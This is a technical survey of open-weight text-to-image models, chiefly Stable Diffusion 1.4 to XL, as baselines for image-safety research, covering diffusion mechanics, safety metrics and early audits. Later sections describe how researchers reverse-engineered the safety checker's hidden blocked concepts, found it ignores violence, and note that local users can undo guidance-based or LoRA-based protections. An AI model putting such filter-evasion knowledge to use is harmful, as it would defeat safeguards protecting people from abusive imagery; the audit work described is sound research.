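# Open-weight text-to-image models as baselines for safety research

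## How text-to-image models work and what published weights let a researcher do

A text-to-image model is a set of neural networks that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Since Stable Diffusion 1 came out in 2022, several developers have published the weights of such models, which are the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine what a network computes. Anyone with a suitable graphics card can run and alter these models. Some people use them to make sexual images of real people without consent, sexualised images of children, or graphic violence. Most published research on preventing such outputs also relies on these models, because the experiments need access that commercial image services do not sell.

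### From prompt to picture

Nearly all of these models use latent diffusion, which Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) set out in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until an image is left. Earlier versions did this directly on pixels, which took a lot of computation. Rombach and colleagues report that the strongest took 150 to 1,000 GPU-days to train, and that producing 50,000 images took about five days on one high-end GPU. To reduce this, they first trained a separate pair of networks, an encoder that compresses an image into a much smaller grid of numbers (the latent) and a decoder that turns the latent back into pixels. The diffusion then happens in the smaller grid.

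In Stable Diffusion 1, at its usual size of 512 by 512 pixels, one generation runs as follows.

1. **Text encoder.** Software cuts the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the text encoder turns them into a sequence of vectors. Stable Diffusion 1 borrows the text half of CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts, as *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes. Its weights stay frozen while the rest of the model trains. Rombach and colleagues had trained their own text encoder jointly with the image network, so the frozen encoder is a later choice and not part of the definition.
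2. **Random latent.** A random number generator, started from an integer called the seed, fills a grid of 64 × 64 × 4 values with Gaussian noise. That is 16,384 numbers, against 786,432 in the finished colour image.
3. **Repeated denoising.** The denoiser takes the noisy latent, the current step and the prompt vectors, and predicts the noise. A sampling rule subtracts some of it and feeds the result back in. Rombach and colleagues used 200 to 250 steps for their text-to-image results; later samplers commonly need 20 to 50.
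4. **Decoder.** One pass through the decoder turns the clean latent into pixels.

The prompt enters the third stage through cross-attention. The denoiser in Stable Diffusion 1 is a U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks its input and then enlarges it again, and cross-attention layers sit at several points along the way. Each layer computes

softmax(QKᵀ/√d) · V

where the queries Q come from positions in the latent, and the keys K and values V come from the prompt vectors. Every position in the picture gets a similarity score with every token, the softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and the position receives the corresponding weighted average of the values. Two fairly small matrices per layer, those that produce K and V, therefore carry all of the prompt's influence on the U-Net. Researchers who want to remove one concept and leave the rest alone have an obvious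 place to start.

### What training asks of the denoiser

Training takes an image's latent z₀, draws random noise ε and a time t, and mixes them:

z_t = α_t z₀ + σ_t ε

The coefficients α_t and σ_t fix how much image and how much noise remain at time t. The denoiser ε_θ, given the mixture, the time and the caption's vectors c, then has to minimise

L = E ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c)‖²

which is the mean squared error between the noise that went in and the noise the network predicts. This simplified loss goes back to *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020), and it gives less weight to nearly clean images so that training concentrates on the harder, noisier cases. The training code added the noise itself, so the right answer is always available. No network could recover the exact noise from one noisy latent, though. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, the best it can do is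 predict the average of all the noise that could have produced what it sees. Many newer models train on a related target, rectified flow, with the same overall procedure.

The training loss does not distinguish wanted from unwanted images, so a model that fits its captioned images well will also fit the objectionable ones. Safety therefore has to come from selecting the data, changing the weights later, or intervening while the model runs.

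### Guidance

A denoiser that trained this way follows its prompt only loosely. The standard correction comes from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training they delete the caption from a random fraction of examples, so that one network learns to predict noise both with a prompt and without. During generation the network makes both predictions at every step, and the sampler combines them:

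e = e_uncond + w(e_cond − e_uncond)

With w = 0 the prompt has no effect, with w = 1 the result is the ordinary prediction for the prompt, and above 1 the sampler moves past that prediction, further from the unprompted one. Suppose the two predictions for a single number in the latent are e_uncond = 0.20 and e_cond = 0.30. At w = 7.5, a common setting for Stable Diffusion, e = 0.20 + 7.5 × 0.10 = 0.95. If the latent number is currently 1.0, with α = 0.8 and σ = 0.6, the implied clean value is (1.0 − 0.6e)/0.8. This is about 1.03 for the plain conditional prediction and 0.54 for the guided one, so guidance has turned a small difference between the two predictions into a large change in the picture.

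Papers differ in how they write the guidance strength. Ho and Salimans use (1 + w)e_cond − w·e_uncond, where w is one less than in the formula above. They found that stronger guidance improves image quality but reduces variety. Guidance of only 1.5 roughly halved the error of Rombach and colleagues' text-to-image model on a standard image-quality measure, from 23.31 to 12.63. Because the two predictions are combined at run time, a developer can rewrite the formula to steer away from unsafe content without changing any weights. Anyone who runs the model on their own machine can undo that change just as easily.

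### What "open-weight" covers

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) uses a somewhat stricter definition for language models, which also requires a full description of the architecture and enough code to run the model on any input. Neither definition covers the training data, the training code or the licence.

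The press and many developers call open-weight models "open source", usually wrongly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that most of these releases include neither the training code nor the dataset. Its examples are all language models. Meta's Llama 4 has downloadable weights, while BLOOM came with weights, data and code but under a licence that restricts use. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024) says that software licences cover the code that defines a network's architecture but not the parameters, which are data. People also dispute how much of its training data an "open source" model must disclose. The Open Source Initiative, in its material on *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, calls it a misunderstanding to equate training data with source code.

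For safety work, the missing training dataset is the most serious gap. Without it, a researcher who finds that a model produces some kind of abusive image cannot tell whether the training set contained such images or whether the model combined elements of harmless ones.

### What weights permit that an API does not

A commercial service usually offers an API, an interface that accepts a prompt and returns an image. The provider may also filter or rewrite the prompt and filter the image, and can change any of these steps, or the model, without notice. Running downloaded weights takes more work but gives a researcher five advantages.

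- *Fixed seeds.* The same weights, prompt, settings and seed give practically the same image every time. Some APIs accept a seed as well, but it guarantees little if the provider has swapped the model behind it.
- *Gradients.* A researcher can calculate how a small change in the prompt vectors, or in any weight, would alter the output. Training needs this, and so do automated searches for inputs that still bring back a concept that somebody claims to have removed.
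- *Internal activations.* The values inside the text encoder and the denoiser are open to inspection and, while an image is forming, to alteration.
- *Retraining*, on new data or towards a new objective.
- *Comparison before and after.* With everything else held constant, any difference between the original model's image and the edited model's image comes from the edit.

One experiment often uses several of these capabilities. *SHIFT* (2026) describes a method that suppresses a concept by altering activations inside a transformer-based image model. Two annotators judged whether the target object was present in 120 images per concept (30 images, with four seeds), without knowing which came from the altered model. Outside researchers could not run this study through an ordinary API.

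Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that rigorous audits need more than black-box access, as their title states: *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) still treats black-box access as the minimum any auditor should have, partly because queries to the real system show how it behaves in practice. A test on bare weights leaves out any filters a company adds to its product, so a service built on the same model may be considerably safer than the model alone.

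### Fine-tuning and LoRA

Fine-tuning means training released weights further, normally on far less data than the original run used. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight and has to keep gradients and running averages for each one in memory, so large models need more memory than ordinary hardware has.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the number of parameters trained during fine-tuning. It leaves each original weight matrix W₀ unchanged and adds a correction, ΔW = BA, where B and A are thin matrices that share a small inner dimension r, the rank. For a matrix with n_in inputs and n_out outputs, a full correction has n_in × n_out parameters, while B and A together have r(n_in + n_out). For a 1,280 × 1,280 matrix and r = 8, that is 20,480 parameters instead of 1,638,400, or one eightieth as many. *LoRA* (2021), which introduced the method for language models, reports up to 10,000 times fewer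 trainable parameters for GPT-3, but only a threefold reduction in GPU memory.

The result is a small file that a user can load alongside the base model, remove again, or merge permanently into the weights. *Semantic-guided LoRA Parameters Generation* (2025) notes that ready-made LoRA files circulate on public sites such as Civitai and Hugging Face. A safety team can publish a protective change this way at almost no cost, but anyone else can train and share a file that does the opposite, and the base model's developer has no technical way to stop it from loading.

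### Three meanings of "baseline"

Safety papers use "baseline" for three different things, often in the same table. *AEGIS* (2026), which proposes a method of concept erasure (changing a model so that it no longer generates a chosen thing), has a table with all three. One column holds the *untouched model*, Stable Diffusion 1.4 as released. Seven more hold the *rival methods*, which are earlier erasure techniques. Every method in the table starts from Stable Diffusion 1.4, so it is also the *shared test model*.

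Comparison with the unmodified model shows how much an intervention changed. A method that leaves 5% of outputs unsafe is a large improvement if the original rate was 60%, but it did almost nothing if the rate was 6%. Comparison with rival methods shows whether an older method, or one that needs less compute, would have done as well. Using the same test model across papers lets readers compare their results, at least in principle, but if researchers test everything on one model, their findings may reflect that model's peculiarities.

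### The usual measures

**Attack success rate** is the share of test attempts that yield an output judged unsafe. The rate depends on what counts as an attempt and who judges the output. Suppose a model gives an unsafe image 5% of the time for some prompt. A paper that uses one image per prompt will report about 5%. A paper that uses ten, and counts the prompt as a success if any of them is unsafe, will report 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, for the same model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published comparisons of AI systems and attack methods rest on mismatches or weak measurements of this sort. The definition can also vary within one paper. *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* (2026) reports a "top-1" rate for nudity and a more lenient "top-3" rate for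 other concepts.

The judge is usually another neural network. For nudity it is commonly NudeNet, which detects exposed body parts and gives each detection a confidence score. *SHIFT* counts individual detections with a confidence above 0.6. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) counts flagged images instead and uses a threshold of 0.8, because NudeNet produces many false alarms at lower settings, so the two papers' numbers are not comparable. Classifiers also don't agree especially well with people. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) compared three classifiers with human labels on 400 generated images. They matched the labels on 59.0% (the safety checker that ships with Stable Diffusion), 73.5% and 89.2% of the images, while flipping a coin would match on about half.

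Results can also be biased when the same classifier both guides generation and scores the output. *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) steers generation with NudeNet, acknowledges that scoring with NudeNet could bias the result, and repeats the evaluation with a second classifier, under which the method still leads. A low nudity rate can also come from general damage to the model, since an edit that ruins every image will pass any nudity detector. Evaluations therefore also need to measure what the edited model can still do.

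**Fréchet Inception Distance (FID)** is the customary one for image quality. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*. A standard image classifier, Inception, converts a set of real images and a set of generated ones into feature vectors. The researcher fits a Gaussian to each set and computes the distance between the two from their means μ and covariances Σ:

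FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

A lower FID is better. The score describes a set of images rather than a single image, and it depends only on means and covariances. In *What FID Hides*, Chen (2026) optimised random noise until those statistics matched a set of real photographs. The result looked like static but scored 24.7, while real held-out photographs scored 58.6. FID also depends on sample size. In another of Chen's tests, the FID between two sets of real images was 24.3 with 2,000 images in each set and 1.99 with 25,000.

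FID also varies by chance. In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) trained 25 copies of one image model that differed only in their random seeds, sampled each ten times, and got FIDs from 33.59 to 35.69. They advise treating differences under about 1.3% as inconclusive. Most of the spread came from retraining, so the margin may be smaller for safety edits that all start from one published checkpoint. But it is not zero, and differences of a few tenths between erasure methods deserve little weight. Erasure papers also tend to compute FID on everyday scenes. *AEGIS*, for example, uses 10,000 images generated from captions in COCO, a standard photograph collection. Damage to the model's output on subjects close to the erased one, such as swimwear or medical illustration after nudity is removed, could easily go unnoticed.

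**CLIP score** measures how well an image matches its prompt, which FID does not measure. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021) designed *CLIPScore* to grade captions for existing images, but image-generation papers use it to grade generated images against their prompts. CLIP converts the image and the text into one vector each, and the score is 2.5 × max(cos, 0), where cos is the cosine of the angle between the vectors. Many papers instead report the cosine times 100, so a "CLIP score" of 31 and one of 0.78 can describe the same match.

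CLIP score is good at detecting whether the right objects are present but poor at judging most other things. *When Cultures Meet* (2025) lists wrong spatial relations, attributes attached to the wrong object, word order and negation among the errors it tends to miss. It also favours plain pictures over the detailed ones that people prefer, according to *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* (2025). Reporting FID alongside it is of limited help. When *Evaluating Text-to-Image and Text-to-Video Synthesis with a Conditional Fréchet Distance* (2025) tuned a weighted mix of the two on COCO, the mix ranked images correctly 60% of the time on COCO but 30% on a second dataset, where it did worse than either measure alone. Some recent work, including *Diversify Diffusion with Temperature Sampling and Variance-Corrective Time Shifting* (2026), instead uses a VQA score, which is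 the probability that a vision-language model answers "yes" when asked whether the image matches the prompt. This score tracks human judgement better on prompts with several objects and relations.

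## 2021 to 2023: Stable Diffusion 1, 2 and XL

Many papers that report these measures compute them on Stable Diffusion, especially its early versions 1.4 and 1.5. The CompVis group at LMU Munich and the company Runway developed version 1 from the latent diffusion research, with computing power from the start-up Stability AI, and released it in August 2022. Stability AI released version 2 that November and XL in July 2023. All three generate images with frozen text encoders, a U-Net conditioned on the prompt through cross-attention, and a separate decoder.

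The network sizes in the table come from *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023). Most of the rest comes from model cards, which developers publish with the weights to describe training, intended uses and known faults.

| | Versions 1.4 and 1.5 | Versions 2.0 and 2.1 | XL 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net parameters | 860 million | 865 million | 2.6 billion |
| Text encoder | CLIP ViT-L, from OpenAI | OpenCLIP ViT-H, from LAION | CLIP ViT-L and OpenCLIP ViT-bigG together |
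| Numbers per prompt vector | 768 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| Image size in pixels | 512 × 512 | 512 × 512 or 768 × 768 | about 1024 × 1024, in many shapes |
| Training data | Public: subsets of LAION-2B(en) | Public: a subset of LAION-5B | An undisclosed "internal dataset" |
| Content filter on the data | None for sexual or violent images | Pornography filter, strict in 2.0 and much looser in 2.1 | None described |
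| Licence | CreativeML OpenRAIL-M | CreativeML Open RAIL++-M | CreativeML Open RAIL++-M |

### A latent 48 times smaller than the picture

The encoder in version 1 shrinks each side of the image by a factor of eight, so a block of 8 × 8 = 64 pixels becomes one position in the latent. A pixel has three values (red, green and blue) and a latent position has four. The saving is therefore 64 × 3/4 = 48:

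512 × 512 × 3 = 786,432 pixel values
64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384 latent values
786,432 / 16,384 = 48

The ratio is the same at other image sizes. XL's 1024 × 1024 image has 3,145,728 pixel values, and its latent has 128 × 128 × 4 = 65,536 values, again one forty-eighth as many. That latent is four times the size of version 1's.

An experiment by Rombach and colleagues supports the factor of eight. They trained models with factors of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, each with the same number of parameters and steps and on a single GPU. After two million steps on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the factor-8 model's FID was 38 points better than that of the factor-1 model, which worked directly on pixels. At a factor of 32, quality soon stopped improving because the encoder had discarded too much of the image. Factors from 4 to 16 gave a good balance. Even at these factors the encoder loses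 some of the image, and the developers list this loss among version 1's limitations.

"High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models" (2021) describes a different text-to-image model from Stable Diffusion 1. That model had 1.45 billion parameters, generated 256 × 256 pixel images, and was trained on LAION-400M, a much smaller dataset than those that followed.

### How versions 1.1 to 1.5 continue one another

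LAION is a German non-profit that compiles public lists of web images and their captions. Its LAION-5B list has more than five billion entries, and LAION-2B(en) is the part with English captions. CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* sets out how the first four checkpoints (saved states of the weights) came from this material:

- Version 1.1 started from random weights. It trained for 237,000 steps at 256 × 256 pixels on LAION-2B(en), then for 194,000 steps at 512 × 512 on 170 million high-resolution images.
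- Version 1.2 continued from 1.1 for 515,000 steps, on images of at least 512 × 512 pixels with a predicted aesthetic score above 5 and an estimated watermark probability below 0.5.
- Version 1.3 continued from 1.2 for 195,000 steps on the same data, but with 10% of the captions left out.
- Version 1.4 also continued from 1.2, for 225,000 steps on a newer aesthetic selection, again with 10% of the captions left out.

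Runway released version 1.5 in October 2022. Its original page is gone, but flishh has preserved the text in *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Like version 1.4, version 1.5 continued training from 1.2 with the same data selection and caption dropping, but it trained for 595,000 steps.

Stable Diffusion 1.3, 1.4 and 1.5 were each trained from version 1.2, despite their sequential numbering. Their training left out some captions to prepare them for classifier-free guidance. Versions 1.1 and 1.2 were not trained this way, which is one reason safety researchers rarely use them.

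Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 both continued training from 1.2, at 2,048 images per step. Version 1.4 processed about 461 million images in that further training, and 1.5 processed about 1.22 billion (counting repeats). Their architectures are identical, so software can load a LoRA file or an edited text encoder made for one into the other. But their weights differ, so an edit may work better on one. A paper that edits 1.5 therefore needs the unsafe-output rate of 1.5 as its baseline, rather than a rate measured on 1.4 in another paper. Readers can't check this if the paper names only "Stable Diffusion v1". The developers' own overview card, *Stable Diffusion* by Rombach and Esser, mistakenly lists 1.4 twice, with different amounts of training.

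### Version 2 changed the encoder and the data together

Stability AI trained version 2 from scratch. Its *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card* lists 550,000 training steps at 256 × 256 pixels and 850,000 at 512 × 512 for the base model. The company then trained the base model further to produce a 768 × 768 version. It reported a total of 200,000 GPU-hours, compared with 150,000 for version 1.

The data again came from LAION, this time filtered for pornography. LAION had built a classifier that scores each image from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be unsafe. Stability AI set the cut-off at 0.1, which it described as conservative in the model card. An image that scored 0.15 was therefore removed, even though it was probably harmless.

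Emad Mostaque, the company's founder, gave child protection as the reason. "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model," he wrote to users, according to the technology news site The Decoder. NSFW ("not safe for work") mostly means pornography here. Meyer (2022) reports the same argument in *Stable Diffusion's push to develop A.I. 'art' technology is like a sprint*. A model trained on images of children and on pornography may be able to combine the two, even if no training image did. A developer who accepts this argument has to remove one of the two subjects from the data, and removing all images of children would leave an obvious gap in a general image model.

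Stable Diffusion 2 replaced OpenAI's CLIP text encoder with OpenCLIP, which LAION trained on its own public data with support from Stability AI. OpenAI had published CLIP's weights but not its training images and captions, so nobody outside OpenAI knew exactly what the encoder had learned. Mostaque hoped the change would give Stability AI more control over later versions and might eventually let artists opt out. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release* also credits the new encoder with better image quality.

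Because version 2 introduced the filter and the new text encoder together, comparing it with version 1 cannot isolate the filter's effect. Suppose that 2.0 produces fewer nude images than 1.5 from the same prompts. The U-Net may have been trained on too few nude images to generate them. The new encoder may also represent the prompts differently, which would change the information the U-Net receives. Or the model may have become worse at generating people in general, which would reduce the rates of both nude images and ordinary portraits.

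Some evidence supports the second and third explanations. After the release, users found that adding "in the style of Greg Rutkowski", a fantasy illustrator, to a prompt no longer had its old effect, and many assumed that Stability AI had deleted artists' work from the data. The Decoder reports that Mostaque denied this and attributed the loss to the encoder, because OpenAI's data had contained many artists and celebrities and LAION's did not. If he was right, the encoder alone could make a concept much harder to generate by name. Stability AI acknowledged in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) that the filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset".

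There were smaller differences too. Version 2 accepted images with an aesthetic score of 4.5, where the later version 1 checkpoints had required 5. The developers had also retrained the image decoder with more computing power. The 768-pixel model learned a different target from version 1's, known as v-prediction, in which the network predicts a mix of noise and clean image,

v = α_t ε − σ_t z₀

instead of the noise ε alone. An erasure method written for noise prediction therefore needs changes before it works properly on that model.

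Comparing 2.0 with 2.1 avoids the encoder problem, since the two share an encoder and an architecture. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2-1 Model Card*, 2.1 is the 768-pixel version 2 model trained for another 55,000 steps under the old cut-off of 0.1 and then 155,000 steps under a cut-off of 0.98, which discards only images that the classifier scores as almost certainly unsafe. Including earlier training, 2.1 spent about 1.75 million steps on strictly filtered data, so the looser filter applied to only about 8% of its training. It also trained for longer than 2.0. The comparison can show how much loosening the filter late in training restores, but a model trained with the loose filter from the start might behave quite differently. Controlled tests that varied only the data filtering came years later.

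### How users received version 2

Users began complaining within days of Stable Diffusion 2's release, and some accused Stability AI of censorship. Artnet News observed that much of the attention went to what the update prohibited, though it also brought higher resolution and new editing tools. A community project called Unstable Diffusion planned a crowdfunding campaign for models without restrictions, and one of its moderators told The Decoder that nobody restricts what an artist's brush can draw.

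Mostaque answered that users could fine-tune the missing material back in. He said that adding content to a trained model is much easier than removing it, so it was better to start with a clean base model that communities could adapt. That is a reasonable argument for filtering early, but it also implies that the filter can do little against a determined user, since anyone with suitable images and a graphics card can teach the model what Stability AI left out.

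Other users were annoyed for practical reasons. Willison (2022), in *29th November 2022*, called 2.0 "a very different model from 1.4/1.5", on which many old prompting tricks had stopped working. He found that negative prompts, which name things the picture should not contain, worked extremely well. A negative prompt takes the place of the empty prompt in classifier-free guidance:

e = e_neg + w(e_cond − e_neg)

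At every step, the sampler then moves away from the prediction for the unwanted concept. Some safety methods that don't change the weights use much the same operation.

Stability AI released 2.1 less than two weeks after 2.0. The company said that 2.0's strict filter had produced too many false positives, and that the new setting still removed adult content but made many of the old prompts work again and produced much better images of people. It also defended the 2.0 data, which it said had greatly improved architecture, interiors, wildlife and landscapes. Neither the company's posts nor the press reports include measured user ratings, so they show what vocal users disliked but not how many users agreed.

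The XL paper contains the closest thing to a measurement of how versions 1.5 and 2.1 compare. Podell and colleagues asked users to pick their favourite image from four models. Version 1.5 received 7.91% of the votes and 2.1 received 6.71%, with the rest going to two forms of XL. Version 2 had a few more months of work and a third more computing power than its predecessor, but it was evidently no more popular, at least on those prompts. The gap is small and the paper does not give the number of votes, so the result does not establish that people preferred 1.5.

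### XL: a larger network and undisclosed data

XL's U-Net is three times the size of its predecessors', mostly because it has more attention. Version 1 spreads its transformer blocks (the units that contain cross-attention) evenly over the U-Net's resolution levels. For XL, Podell and colleagues removed the blocks from the finest level, citing efficiency. They stacked two blocks at each attention point in the next level and ten at each in the coarsest, and dropped a fourth level. At 1024 × 1024 pixels, the finest level has 128 × 128 = 16,384 positions. Self-attention, which compares every position with every other, would have to process about 268 million pairs there, sixteen times the number for version 1's 64 × 64 grid. In total, XL has 70 cross-attention layers, compared with 16 in version 1.

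XL also passes the prompt to the U-Net differently. It runs two text encoders and joins their outputs, so each token's vector has 768 + 1,280 = 2,048 numbers. One of the encoders also produces a single summary vector for the entire prompt. XL combines this vector with the U-Net's noise-level signal, so it affects the image without passing through cross-attention. An erasure method that rewrites only the K and V matrices covers every route the prompt can take in version 1, but misses the summary vector in XL. XL also has more layers to edit, and its matrices have different shapes, so an edit computed for 1.5 will not load into XL.

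Two other changes dealt with faults in earlier training. Version 1 had discarded small images, but doing that at XL's starting resolution of 256 × 256 would have removed 39% of the data. Podell and colleagues kept the small images and gave the network each image's original size, so it could learn to associate blur with small originals. On ImageNet at 512 × 512 pixels, discarding small images gave an FID of 43.84, keeping them gave 39.76, and keeping them with the size information gave 36.53. They also supplied the coordinates of random crops, because earlier models trained on cropped images had learned to cut off heads. An optional second network, the refiner, then improves fine detail in backgrounds and faces.

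XL was much more popular in the four-way vote, taking 36.93% of votes without the refiner and 48.44% with it. Yet its FID on COCO was the worst of the three generations, and its CLIP score was only slightly better. Podell and colleagues conclude that these measures do not suit general text-to-image models. This matters for safety papers mainly when they compare different base models. If an erasure paper reports a lower FID for an edited 1.5 than for an edited XL, that does not show that the method used on 1.5 does less damage, because the unedited 1.5 already has a lower FID than the unedited XL. Comparing FID before and after editing a single model is still informative, within the limits of chance variation and sample size.

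Less is publicly known about XL's training data than about the data for versions 1 and 2. Podell and colleagues describe an "internal dataset" and show the distribution of its image sizes, but they do not identify the images or mention a filter for sexual or violent content. The limitations they list are hands, photorealism, written text, social bias and attributes that spill over from one object to another. If XL generates more or less nudity than 1.5, outsiders cannot search the training data for the cause or tell whether the developers filtered it.

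### Why 1.4 and 1.5 suited safety research

Version 1 was small enough for university groups and hobbyists to use. CompVis advises people whose graphics card has less than 10 GB of memory to load the model at half precision, which uses two bytes per number instead of four. The U-Net's 860 million weights then take up about 1.7 GB. Full fine-tuning needs more memory because each weight is stored with its gradient and the optimizer's two running averages. At four bytes each, these come to 16 bytes per weight, or 13.8 GB for version 1, before counting the intermediate values for the images. A consumer card with 24 GB could just about manage this. XL needs 41.6 GB by the same calculation, more than any consumer card had in 2023. LoRA and other partial methods reduce the memory needed for both models, but version 1 let researchers train every weight and repeat the experiment often.

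Training such a model from scratch took CompVis 150,000 GPU-hours on 256 data-centre GPUs, or about 24 days without interruption. Few academic groups could have paid for one such training run, let alone several that differed only in their safety measures. This largely explains why early safety work concentrated on altering finished models rather than testing different training sets.

The licence presented few obstacles to safety research. OpenRAIL-M allows anyone to use, change and redistribute the weights, including commercially, provided they pass on a list of prohibited uses such as harassment and the exploitation of minors. A researcher could therefore publish an edited checkpoint for others to test. The model card lists the "safe deployment of models which have the potential to generate harmful content" first among its suggested research topics. However, it also lists intentionally creating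 images that people would find disturbing as misuse, with no explicit exception for safety tests. Versions 2 and XL came with very similar terms, so the licence helps explain why researchers chose Stable Diffusion over commercial services such as DALL-E 2 and Midjourney, but does little to explain why they stayed with version 1.

Stable Diffusion 1 also had public training data, which was a rarer advantage. Its model card links to a search tool for LAION's images, which CompVis suggests using to detect memorised pictures. The developers had not removed duplicates from the data and had noticed that the model memorised some repeated images. In their 2021 paper, Rombach and colleagues considered it unclear how far diffusion models reveal their training data. Until LAION took the dataset offline in December 2023, other researchers could compare a generated image with the likely originals, or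 check how often a concept appeared in the data before trying to erase it.

Version 1 came with one safeguard, a separate program called the safety checker. CompVis' official repository, *stable-diffusion-v1-4*, has separate folders for the checker, the U-Net, the text encoder, and the image encoder and decoder. After an image is generated, the checker converts it into a CLIP vector, compares this with stored vectors for a fixed set of unwanted concepts, and flags the image if any similarity exceeds that concept's threshold. According to flishh's copy of the 1.5 model card, the developers hid the list of concepts to make the filter harder to reverse-engineer, though the first audits soon examined it.

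The checker plays no part in generating the image, so researchers can measure the model alone and then with the checker. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2023), an early study of inappropriate output, did not use the checker to identify inappropriate images because it had a high rate of false positives. Keeping the checker separate also made it easy to lose. In *Stable Diffusion v2*, a thread on the forum of the teaching group fast.ai, a user who ran an image bot found that the checker appeared to be off by default in the new version and could not find instructions for turning it back on. Another user had assumed that the filtered training data made version 2 safe by itself.

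Shared software made experiments easier to repeat. Hugging Face's Diffusers library loads Stable Diffusion 1.4 or 1.5 in a few lines of code, and graphical programs such as ComfyUI and Automatic1111 run the same weights. A safety method that changes only the text encoder can be released as a single file, which Diffusers loads in place of the original encoder. Version 1 also attracted many users early. According to Stability AI, its code received 33,000 stars (user bookmarks) on GitHub in under two months, and hundreds of other models were derived from it. After the first erasure papers reported results on 1.4, later authors had good reason to use it too, because they could compare their results directly with the earlier ones.

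Weak filtering probably explains researchers' preference for version 1 over version 2 better than hardware or data access does, since both versions needed similar hardware and relied on public data. Version 1's training images were filtered by size, aesthetic quality and watermarks. According to its model card, LAION-5B contains adult material, and the model is "not fit for product use" without further safety mechanisms. This is a serious fault in a product, but it gave researchers something to remove when testing erasure methods.

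The starting rate also affects how many images a test needs. If a method halves the share of unsafe images from 40% to 20%, detecting the change takes about 80 images from each model, by the usual standard of an 80% chance of detection at the 5% significance level. Detecting a drop from 4% to 2% takes about 1,140 images from each. A small group could run the first test on one graphics card in an afternoon and have people check the labels. The second test would take much longer and rely more on an automatic classifier, whose false alarms might well outnumber the images that are actually unsafe.

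## 2022 and 2023: the first safety audits

Within seven months of Stable Diffusion's release in August 2022, researchers had reverse-engineered its safety checker, measured how often the model produced offensive images, recovered photographs from its training data, and compared its pictures of workers with US labour statistics. Some of this work required the published files, but the rest required only a very large number of images, which a commercial service could in principle have supplied.

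### The safety checker's hidden list

Stable Diffusion's developers published the safety checker's code but stored the concepts it blocks only as CLIP vectors. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) read the code and worked out which words the vectors stood for.

The checker has 17 of these vectors, each with its own threshold, and returns a black image if the picture's similarity to any of them exceeds that vector's threshold. Comparing a picture with a word works, roughly, because CLIP learned to give a picture and its caption similar vectors, so a word's vector can detect pictures of what the word means. If an image is close to any of three further "special care" concepts, the checker lowers the 17 thresholds, but these concepts don't block images by themselves.

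To identify the words, Rando and colleagues computed vectors for a long list of candidates and looked for matches. They recovered 15 of the 17 exactly and found near matches for the other two. All 17 concern nudity or sex. The special care concepts describe children, so the checker is stricter about sexual content when a child seems to be in the picture, but it has no rule against violence or gore, even in pictures of children. The documentation mentioned none of this, so a developer who installed the checker to keep gore out of a children's app would have had no warning that it didn't do this.

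The checker also blocked harmless pictures. It rejected 8 of 15 images for a prompt about Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, but none when the researchers replaced him with Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman". The sample is tiny, but it suggests that CLIP had learned an odd association.

The developers agreed that the checker was far from perfect and told Rando and colleagues that they had hidden the words to spare users explicit language, which is not the reason the model card gives. Rando and colleagues replied that secrecy did more harm than good because it kept app developers from seeing what they still had to filter themselves. The findings spread slowly. Two years later, *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) still described the 17 concepts as unrevealed. In its tests, the checker flagged 131 of 11,685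 photographs without people (1.1%). On ordinary photographs of people, it flagged women more often than men, as did the two other classifiers tested. According to *Adversarial Nibbler* (2024), a public red-teaming project, the checker caught only 40% of the images that people had marked unsafe, partly because many were not sexual.

Someone with only API access could have found the gap on violence and the false alarms by sending prompts and noting which images the service blocked. Finding the list, the thresholds and the rule about children required the checker's own files, but not the image model's weights.

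### I2P: what ordinary prompts produce

*Safe Latent Diffusion*, by a group based mainly at TU Darmstadt, proposed a way to prevent unwanted content from forming. To test it, the group compiled Inappropriate Image Prompts (I2P), a collection that many later safety papers adopted.

The prompts come from Lexica, a public gallery of Stable Diffusion images and the prompts users wrote to make them. The group searched it for 26 words and phrases in seven categories (hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity) and collected the prompts from up to 250 images per search term. Removing duplicates left 4,703 prompts. Few look alarming; a standard classifier for abusive language rated only 1.5% of them toxic.

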